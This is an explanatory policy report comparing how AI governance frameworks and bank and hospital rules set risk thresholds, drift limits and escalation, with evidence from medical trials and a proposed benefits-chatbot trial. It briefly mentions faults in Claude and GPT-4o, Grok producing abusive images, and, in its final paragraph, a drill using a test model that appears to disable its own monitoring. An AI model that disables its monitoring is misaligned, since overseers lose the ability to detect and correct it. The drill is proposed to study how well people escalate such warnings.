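Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can follow the EU's Code of Practice (2025) to show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, decide which tiers are acceptable and allow a safety margin. If a model's risk is unacceptable, the developer must take further measures, such as restricting the model or withholding it.

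The developer defines the tiers and so sets its own limits, as developers do in their own policies. But signatories must send their risk assessments to the Commission's AI Office, which can compare limits across companies. They must also update an assessment when they have reason to think that a model's risk has changed materially. This requirement covers drift but sets no numerical tolerance for it.

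Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties for these models apply either way. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that breach those duties up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### How US bank guidance changed

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued a letter known as SR 11-7, which was the main US guidance on the risks of bank models for 15 years. The agencies expected banks to have each model checked independently, review it at least once a year, and document it in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it worked.

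On 17 April 2026, those two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, which defines model risk in financial terms. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew a booklet from its examiners' handbook and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring.

The Federal Reserve text still describes much of the old approach, including independent challenge by experts, validation before a model's first use, and regular comparison of the model's outputs with actual outcomes. If errors persist outside the bank's "established performance thresholds", the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. The bank sets those thresholds. The guidance suggests no values for them, gives no deadline for acting and does not mention escalation. Its documentation section is one short paragraph, which says that adequate records help but no longer describes what makes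 them adequate.

Two statements in SR 26-2 drew the most attention. The first, in a footnote, excludes generative and agentic AI from its scope because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". SR 26-2 therefore covers a bank's statistical model for predicting loan defaults but not a language model that advises customers on which loan to apply for. The footnote leaves the controls on generative and agentic AI to the bank's own risk management.

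The other statement is that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". This is a smaller change than it seems, because it applies rules from 2021 under which no US supervisory guidance is binding. SR 11-7 was also non-binding for its last five years. Regulators can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. To criticise a bank for having no drift tolerance, an examiner would have to show that the omission is unsafe, not just that it departs from the guidance, and this is harder to show before anything has gone wrong.

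*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, objects most strongly to the guidance's exclusion of agents. SR 11-7 was written for individual models, each with a named owner and performance thresholds, but agents pass their outputs to one another, so an error can spread through a whole process. The article cites a Deloitte report in which close to three-quarters of companies planned to deploy autonomous agents within two years, but only 21% had a mature way of governing them.

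The OCC filled part of this gap in November with a framework for its own examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The US government adopted "super intelligence" this autumn as its term for what it used to call artificial intelligence. The framework, OCC (2026), bases the strength of controls more on what could go wrong than on how advanced the technology is. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may need tighter controls than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

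The OCC's framework is permissive about thresholds, however. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), reports that metrics, thresholds and escalation "may be calibrated" to a system's consequences, autonomy and rate of change. Monitoring may cover rare but harmful events as well as average performance, which is useful advice because averages hid the faults in Claude. The framework creates no requirements for banks, and the OCC does not require them to define a separate risk appetite for AI. The framework guides examiners at only one of the three agencies behind SR 26-2.

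### Bank rules in the UK, Canada and Singapore

Other regulators have included the newer systems. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) set out its expectations in supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate capital. The statement does not exempt generative AI, and its definition of a model allows for qualitative outputs, so it can cover a system that produces text. The PRA expects the board to approve the bank's appetite for model risk, a named senior manager to be accountable for the arrangements, and the bank to have a process for escalating exceptions, but the statement gives no figures for acceptable error.

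Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions has revised its Guideline E-23 to include AI and machine learning explicitly. The new version takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers insurers as well as banks. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed AI risk guidelines for all financial institutions, covering generative AI and agents. Breaching the authority's guidelines is not an offence, but the authority can count a breach against an institution when assessing how risky it is. US regulators' stated policy rules out that kind of informal pressure.

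A bank with offices in London and New York could therefore run the same customer chatbot under two regimes. In London, the chatbot could fall within the rules on model risk, and a senior manager would be accountable for it, while in New York it would fall outside SR 26-2.

### The frameworks compared

| Framework | Who sets the tolerance | Figure for acceptable risk | Drift | Escalation | If an organisation ignores it |
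|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework and playbook | The organisation | None | Suggests recording how much is acceptable | Suggests incident plans | No penalty |
| ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 | The organisation | None | Monitoring, with no set limit | A process for reporting concerns (42001) | Possible loss of certificate (42001 only) |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider | None | Lifelong monitoring, with no set limit | Written responsibilities; serious incidents go to authorities | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
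| EU Code of Practice | The developer | None | New assessment after a material change | Reports to the AI Office | Must show compliance another way; fines for breaching the Act |
| *AI Risk Management Toolkit* | Senior leaders | Example scales only | Alerts when live results differ from tests | Thresholds for switching a system off | No stated penalty |
| SR 26-2 (Federal Reserve) | The bank | None | Monitoring against the bank's own thresholds | Not mentioned | No criticism for that alone |
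| OCC examiner framework | The bank | None | Monitoring suited to the system | "May be calibrated" | Creates no requirements |
| UK, Canadian and proposed Singaporean bank rules | The board or senior managers | None | Monitoring against the bank's own limits | Problems go to management | Supervisors can hold it against the bank |

Almost all the frameworks let the organisation set its own threshold values, and only some require thresholds at all. The AI Act requires them for tests before release, but not for monitoring afterwards, when drift happens. The Code of Practice requires them of companies that sign it, and ISO/IEC 42001 requires them of companies that want a certificate. The US and UK government documents only recommend thresholds or assume that organisations have them.

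### Exceptions

Most of the numbers in these frameworks are thresholds that determine who must comply. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and SR 26-2 is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets. Other numbers set deadlines for reporting incidents or periods for keeping records. None of the numbers limits how many errors an organisation may accept.

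Outright bans are a partial exception, because the legislature itself decides that a practice is unacceptable. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. But if a system is not intended for this, the ban applies only when such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. According to the European Union, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and prevent such output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Thousands of images an hour, as Grok produced, would clearly be too many. A provider whose system produces one such image in ten million attempts still has to decide whether that is rare enough.

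Banking has a much clearer exception, which is older than any AI framework. In 1996 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards, introduced a test for models that predict trading losses. The model estimates a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days, or two or three times in 250 trading days, and the bank counts how often it actually does. A count of up to four puts the model in a green zone, five to nine in a yellow zone and ten or more in a red zone. The bank generally has to hold more capital as the count rises above four.

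An accurate model has about an 11% chance of landing in the yellow or red zone by bad luck. A model whose limit the bank exceeds on 2% of days, twice as often as it should, has about a 56% chance. The test therefore misses many poor models in any one year, but it has a threshold set outside the bank, a fixed baseline and a consequence that managers can't easily argue away.

The test is possible because every bank predicts the same kind of quantity and learns the true value the next day. Few AI systems meet both conditions. Lenders learn late whether a credit model's predictions were right, and two benefits agencies might disagree on what counts as a wrong answer.

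### Whether frameworks should set the numbers

One argument for leaving numbers out is that AI systems vary so much that a single figure for all high-risk AI would be wrong for most of it. An error rate of 0.5% might be tolerable for a benefits chatbot, far too strict for a system that recommends films, and lethal for one that sets insulin doses. NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) notes that requirements and evaluation methods can vary significantly between applications.

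Fixed numbers can also lead organisations to do only the minimum. If the law allowed benefits chatbots an error rate of 0.5%, an agency with a rate of 0.2% could cut its checks and let the number of wrong answers rise from 200 to 500 a week while still complying. A number written into law would also become outdated quickly. The OCC expects to keep updating its framework as the technology changes, which is much easier to do with guidance than with legislation.

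However, an organisation that sets its own limit has a reason to set a lenient one. Suppose one agency tolerates 0.3% wrong answers and has 0.4%, while another tolerates 2% and has 1.5%. The first must report a breach, while the second can report full compliance even though its error rate is nearly four times as high. If boards and newspapers see only the number of breaches, the first agency will learn to choose a looser limit. Outsiders can't correct for this unless both agencies publish their limits and count errors in the same way.

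AI systems vary too much for one numerical limit to suit them all, but regulators could reasonably set one for each common use. Benefits advice in one country, for example, is similar enough across agencies for a regulator to define a wrong answer, write a shared set of test questions and require every agency to publish its results and its tolerance. After a year, the regulator would know what error rates are achievable and could set a ceiling. Each agency would also need a drift tolerance measured from its own baseline, so that a good service could not decline to the legal minimum.

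The UK government could start without new legislation. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* already encourages departments to keep a central log of AI risks and share it with the Government Digital Service. If each entry also gave the department's tolerance, the latest measured error rate and the definition of an error, the service could see which departments had set unusually loose limits for similar systems and ask them why.

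## Whether thresholds and monitoring reduce harm over time

There is very little evidence that limits such as a regulator's error ceiling for benefits chatbots make people safer. Nobody appears to have published a study that gave some organisations an AI escalation rule or drift tolerance, withheld it from others and compared the resulting harm. The experiments on documentation measured what engineers noticed or wrote rather than harm. OpenAI and Anthropic changed their procedures after the GPT-4o and Claude episodes, but without a comparison group.

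*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) comes closest to testing whether thresholds and monitoring reduce harm over time. It examined 480 incidents from the public AI Incident Database. Organisations detected only 24 through their own monitoring, while journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits exposed the rest. In an automated search of the incident reports, 87.5% of the internally detected incidents and 5.3% of the others showed at least some sign of the monitoring that the EU AI Act requires.

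This comparison is partly circular, because the search counted the method of detection as one sign of monitoring. It also measures compliance rather than harm. As Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge, companies that monitor their systems may be better run in other ways, and the database probably misses problems that companies find and fix before anyone else notices, which is when monitoring works best.

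Some healthcare companies have published results from their own systems. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) reports tests of successive versions of an AI care agent before release. Incorrect advice that could cause minor harm fell from 1.89% to 0.08%, and advice that risked severe harm fell from 0.33% to 0.00%. Repeated testing and repair probably contributed, but the figures don't isolate the effect of any threshold, and they measure performance in tests, not harm to patients. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes how clinicians' reviews led to improvements in a coaching tool that had held more than 350,000 conversations. The paper explains how the team developed its oversight system but doesn't test it against an alternative.

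*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) compared visits with and without a tool that warns clinicians about possible mistakes. Visits with the tool had 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In an earlier induction period, before the clinics actively encouraged staff to use the tool, treatment errors were only 4% lower, a difference that could have been due to chance. The tool checked people's work rather than an AI system's, but the result suggests that warnings do much more good when managers help staff act on them.

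### Why company surveys prove little

Several surveys link good AI governance to less harm. Infosys' *Responsible Enterprise AI in the Agentic Era* reports that the companies that best met its standards had 39% lower costs per incident. In EY's *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?*, companies with a defined set of principles reported 30% fewer risks. Both firms sell services in this area.

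The surveys differ on how common AI incidents are. In Infosys' survey, 95% of executives reported a problem with AI in the past two years, and 99% of companies in EY's survey reported financial losses from AI risks. In McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), about 8% of organisations reported an incident. The respondents must have been counting very different things.

Companies also choose whether to invest in governance, so one with careful managers and money to spare may write good policies and have fewer accidents even if the policies have no effect. Infosys' top group contained only 25 of its 1,500 respondents, so a few expensive incidents could have changed the group's average considerably. Executives may also misjudge their own programmes. BizTechReports' *Many Large Organizations Are Overestimating Their Responsible AI Maturity* describes an older survey by the consulting firm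 BCG in which 55% of respondents did so.

Better monitoring can also make a company look worse, because it detects a larger share of incidents. Suppose a company has 100 incidents a year and detects 20. New monitoring cuts the total to 70 and detects 60% of them, so reported incidents rise to 42 even though actual incidents fall by 30%. Similarly, Infosys found that companies with more than 25 responsible AI staff reported 16% higher losses than those with smaller teams, which it attributes to their running more AI projects and detecting more problems.

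Growing use distorts incident counts too. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) warns that incident reports are likely to persuade people that AI is becoming more hazardous when it is only becoming more common. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) therefore estimates harm relative to use. In its case study of chatbots and self-harm, estimated harm rose more slowly than use, so each use seemed to be getting safer.

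### Emergency teams in Australian hospitals

Hospitals provide stronger evidence because researchers there have tested an escalation rule in a randomised trial. *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (MERIT study investigators, 2005) reports the trial, known as MERIT, which assigned 12 Australian hospitals to introduce a medical emergency team and 11 to carry on as before. The first group told staff to call the team whenever a patient met set criteria, which they displayed on posters and attached to ID badges.

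The hospitals with the new teams made 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the others. But their combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned intensive care admissions was 5.31 per 1,000, compared with 5.86 in the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64).

Staff often did not follow the rule, calling the team for only 30% of patients who met the criteria and later went into intensive care. *Evaluating processes of care and outcomes of children in hospital (EPOCH)*, the protocol for a later trial, reports that fewer than half of the patients urgently admitted to intensive care had met the criteria. Together, these figures imply that staff applied the rule to fewer than 15% of urgent admissions, though this leaves out patients whom an early call kept out of intensive care. The protocol also reports that staff in both groups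 of hospitals referred about 90% of patients who met the criteria to intensive care teams, so the formal rule may have added little to what staff already did.

The MERIT trial could have missed a real benefit from medical emergency teams. Chrysochoou and Gunn (2006) explain in *Demonstrating the benefit of medical emergency teams (MET) proves more difficult than anticipated* that the researchers had expected 18 hospitals to be enough to detect a 30% reduction in serious events. These events were rarer than expected and hospitals varied more, so the trial would have needed more than 100 hospitals. It also allowed only four months of preparation and six months of follow-up.

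*Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* reports that a hospital that prepared for 12 months had 5.6 times as many calls per 1,000 patients as the MERIT hospitals, and lower long-term mortality after major surgery. The study was not randomised and covered only surgical patients at one hospital, and surgical patients may need more calls. *Why don't hospital staff activate the rapid response system (RRS)?* cites a reanalysis of MERIT in which early calls were associated with fewer cardiac arrests and deaths. However, hospitals where staff call early may also give better care in other ways.

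The trial's control group shows why comparing incidents before and after an AI policy can be a misleading way to judge it. *Six year audit of cardiac arrests and medical emergency team calls* reports that cardiac arrests fell from 2.08 to 1.47 and unexpected deaths from 1.63 to 1.11 across the MERIT hospitals, including those without the new teams. If every hospital had introduced a team, a before-and-after study could have credited the teams with a 29% fall in cardiac arrests.

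Hospital staff sometimes fail to call the emergency team, and staff overseeing AI will probably fail to escalate in the same way. Barbosa, Gomes and colleagues (2016), in *Failure to activate the in-hospital emergency team*, found a similar failure in 22.1% of the emergency team activations they reviewed at a Portuguese hospital. An organisation that uses AI should therefore expect staff to miss many cases that meet its escalation threshold, and should audit how many. Unlike a hospital ward, it can use software to escalate anything countable without waiting for a person to call. However, an emergency team can examine and treat a patient within minutes, while a head of risk may be able to do little except switch the AI system off.

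### Surgical checklists

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist, which has 19 items for an operating team to confirm, had promising early results. In a 2009 study, complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0% after hospitals introduced the checklist, and deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. Thousands of hospitals then adopted it or expressed interest.

*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 100,000 operations in 101 hospitals before the province adopted checklists with a similar number afterwards. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The results are compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, so the checklists may have reduced deaths slightly but almost certainly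 did not halve them.

In 2013 almost all of Ontario's large community hospitals reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* reports that Lucian Leape, a public health researcher at Harvard, doubted such figures. A nurse can tick every box without the surgeon paying attention. Inattentive use may not fully explain Ontario's results, because 97 of the 101 hospitals had run an educational programme or made some other special effort to introduce the checklist, and early adopters did no better than late ones. Ontario's death rate also started at less than half the rate in the 2009 study, which left less room for improvement.

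Ontario's main comparison ended six months after each hospital introduced its checklist, so it can't show whether any benefit would have lasted or grown. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* summarises a longer study, of Scottish hospital admissions between 2000 and 2014. The death rate among surgical patients fell by 0.003 percentage points a year before the checklist, by 0.069 points a year during its introduction and by 0.019 points a year afterwards. Patients who did not have surgery showed no such trend. The improvement slowed after the introduction but did not reverse. The checklist was part of a larger national safety programme, which may account for some of the improvement.

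Ontario's experience is relevant to any AI rule that regulators enforce by counting completed documents. A regulator that looked only at compliance there would have seen a nearly complete success. Keeping staff attentive is probably harder with AI, because a surgical team works in one room for a few hours, whereas several teams may share responsibility for an AI system that runs for years.

### Alerts for sepsis

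Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. Many US hospitals use AI models that monitor patients' records and alert staff when sepsis seems likely. These alerts apply an escalation threshold to the patient's condition, not to faults in the AI.

Hundreds of hospitals adopted a sepsis prediction model from Epic, a medical records software company, before outsiders had tested it thoroughly. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis, and found that it performed much worse than Epic had reported. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* notes that, in earlier research on admitted patients, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and 12% of its alerts were correct. At those rates, it would have flagged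 nearly one in five of the stays in the 2021 study and missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases.

The model also performed worse before doctors suspected a problem, when staff most needed it. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that it identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases overall, but in only 53% when it used data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. It had partly learned to detect that a doctor was already suspicious. Staff in one health system acknowledged 13% of its alerts in 2023.

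Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, and it did better than the old version in all four. The other system with a substantial record is the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), from Johns Hopkins University. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports its results in five hospitals.

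| System | Cases caught | Alerts that were correct | Patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic, original version | 33% | 12% | Nearly 20% |
| Epic, new version | 60% (fixed by the researchers) | 13% to 26% | About 5% to 19% |
| TREWS | 82% | 38% of those that clinicians evaluated | About 7% |

The studies defined sepsis and counted alerts differently, so the table gives only a rough comparison. False alarms remain a problem with the new Epic model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* counted every prediction separately and found about 24 false alerts for each true one.

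Two details of the Epic research apply beyond hospitals. The new model needed a cut-off score of 14 in one health system and 37 in another to catch 60% of cases, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could miss many more patients than it expected. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model in August 2025, four years after the study that criticised it. Organisations can keep using a system after a published study finds that it performs badly, unless someone is obliged to act on the finding.

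### How much the response matters

The most encouraging result on deaths comes from TREWS, a sepsis alert system. A 2022 study of five hospitals found that patients with sepsis were 18% less likely to die in hospital when clinicians responded promptly to its alerts, according to Medical Device Network. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared the system in 2026 based on this study. Cleveland Clinic had already introduced it in 13 hospitals (Cleveland Clinic, 2025).

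The study compared prompt responses with slow ones, not hospitals with and without TREWS, so it is better evidence about the value of a quick response than about the value of the alert. Patients were also not randomly assigned to a quick response. Suppose sepsis kills 12% of patients with obvious symptoms and 20% of those with confusing ones, however fast anyone reacts. If 85% of the patients who get a prompt response have obvious symptoms, compared with 50% of the rest, the death rates will be 13.2% and 16%. Prompt responses will appear to cut deaths by about 18% even though they have no effect. Researchers can adjust for differences between patients only if those differences were recorded.

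Randomised trials partly support the claim that thresholds and monitoring reduce harm. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a trial with 598 emergency patients in which the warning also went automatically to a pharmacist. The median wait for antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3, and patients spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. In a Thai trial, an alert raised the share of patients treated within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. The pharmacist in the first trial was a named recipient who could act on the warning, and many escalation rules for AI have no such recipient.

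Evidence on deaths is weaker. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts. But such a figure can mislead if deaths were already falling. *Digital innovation in healthcare* used records of 718,000 patients in four English hospital groups from 2010 to 2020 and found that the odds of death fell by 5% to 12% after hospitals introduced screening tools. Once the researchers allowed for existing trends, the reduction was significant in only two of the three groups that had introduced a tool.

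Sepsis alerts probably save some lives where staff respond quickly. That supports putting deadlines in escalation rules for AI, but the size of the benefit won't carry over. Hospitals have an effective treatment and usually learn within weeks whether the patient survived, whereas a company that escalates a worrying conversation may have no remedy as good as antibiotics and may never find out what happened to the user.

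### Drift in clinical models

Evidence on drift limits is even scarcer. No multi-year study seems to have randomly assigned hospitals to different drift tolerances or model-updating rules and then measured harm to patients. The validation of Epic's new model covered between two and 17 months at each health system, starting when staff began using it, and did not measure the model's effect on deaths. Xu's comparison of retrained and unchanged mortgage models ran for much longer but measured predictions rather than harm to borrowers.

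Such a study would be hard to interpret, because a successful alert changes the data used to judge it. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment. If staff prevent 15 of those cases, only 25 of the 100 develop it, and the share of correct alerts seems to fall from 40% to 25%. That drop could trigger a drift alarm even though it came from successful treatment. If engineers then retrained the model on these records, it might score similar patients as low risk and stop flagging them.

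Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Researchers often identify sepsis partly from orders for blood cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have affected their study of the new Epic model. They were somewhat reassured that recorded sepsis rates had not changed since the model's introduction. They would have preferred to test both versions without showing staff any alerts, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care.

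A benefits agency could run this kind of silent test much more easily. If it sends disability questions to human advisers because the chatbot gets them wrong, it can still have the chatbot draft answers that no claimant sees, so nobody is exposed to bad advice. Advisers could grade a sample every month against the original baseline to see whether the chatbot had improved.

### A study that could settle the question

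A trial that randomised 120 local councils whose chatbots advise residents on benefits could avoid most of the weaknesses of these studies. Sixty councils would carry on as before. The other 60 would adopt an escalation rule with a named recipient and a deadline, a drift tolerance measured from a fixed baseline, and a record of every decision. The trial would run for three years, and the main comparison would use only the third, when the initial enthusiasm should have worn off. Measuring the first year as well would show how much of any improvement had faded.

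The main outcome would be the share of conversations in which a wrong answer could cost someone money. Independent advisers who did not know which group a council was in would check a random sample of 2,000 conversations per council in each measured year. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends collecting data on harm in the same way in both groups. The new rules would lead councils to find more of their own errors, so the councils' own incident counts could not be used to compare the groups.

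Suppose the error rate in the third year would be 0.40% without the new rules, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 0.28%. If councils vary a lot (a standard deviation of half the average rate) and 2,000 conversations are checked at each, a standard formula gives about 52 councils per group, so 60 leaves room for some to drop out. Checking 10,000 conversations per council would reduce the number needed only to about 38, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between councils. With 2,000 conversations per council, at five minutes each and £40 an hour, each year of measurement would cost about £800,000.

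To measure actual losses, the researchers would also contact everyone in the sample who got a wrong answer, give them the right one, and ask what they had done and what they had lost. If a quarter of them had followed the advice, this would identify about 120 affected people in the first group and 84 in the second. The researchers should report results separately for people writing in a second language. They should also record the rules' drawbacks, including false alarms, staff time and claimants who got no answer because a council had switched a topic off.

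The researchers would also have to check that councils followed the rules. After MERIT, it was unclear whether emergency teams didn't work or staff hadn't called them often enough. Each month, auditors could look for cases that met the escalation threshold and record how many of them staff had escalated on time. If councils in both groups used the same supplier's chatbot, a fix prompted by one council's escalation would benefit the comparison group too, and the trial would understate the effect. The researchers would need to log such fixes. They could reduce the problem by assigning all of a supplier's customers to the same group, though the trial would then have to be larger.

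Councils would be easier to recruit for a stepped-wedge trial, in which every unit eventually gets the new system, in random order. *Leveraging electronic medical records to evaluate a computerized decision support system* describes one that covered 134 wards in five German hospitals. Hughes-Gooding, Baggio and colleagues, in *Sample size requirements and intra-cluster correlations for stepped wedge cluster randomised trials*, calculate that such a trial in 50 intensive care units would have about an 82% chance of detecting a fall of 2.7 percentage points in the death rate. But once every council had the rules, no comparison group would remain to show whether the benefit lasted.

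Researchers could plant realistic warning signs, such as a test model that appears to disable its own monitoring, at developers that agreed to take part, without telling the staff on duty. They could randomise which teams work under a binding deadline, then compare how many warnings each team escalates and how quickly it stops the model. Repeating the drills for several years would show whether staff still responded after many false alarms. Such a trial could not measure whether thresholds prevent a catastrophe, because there are too few frontier developers and the events are too rare.
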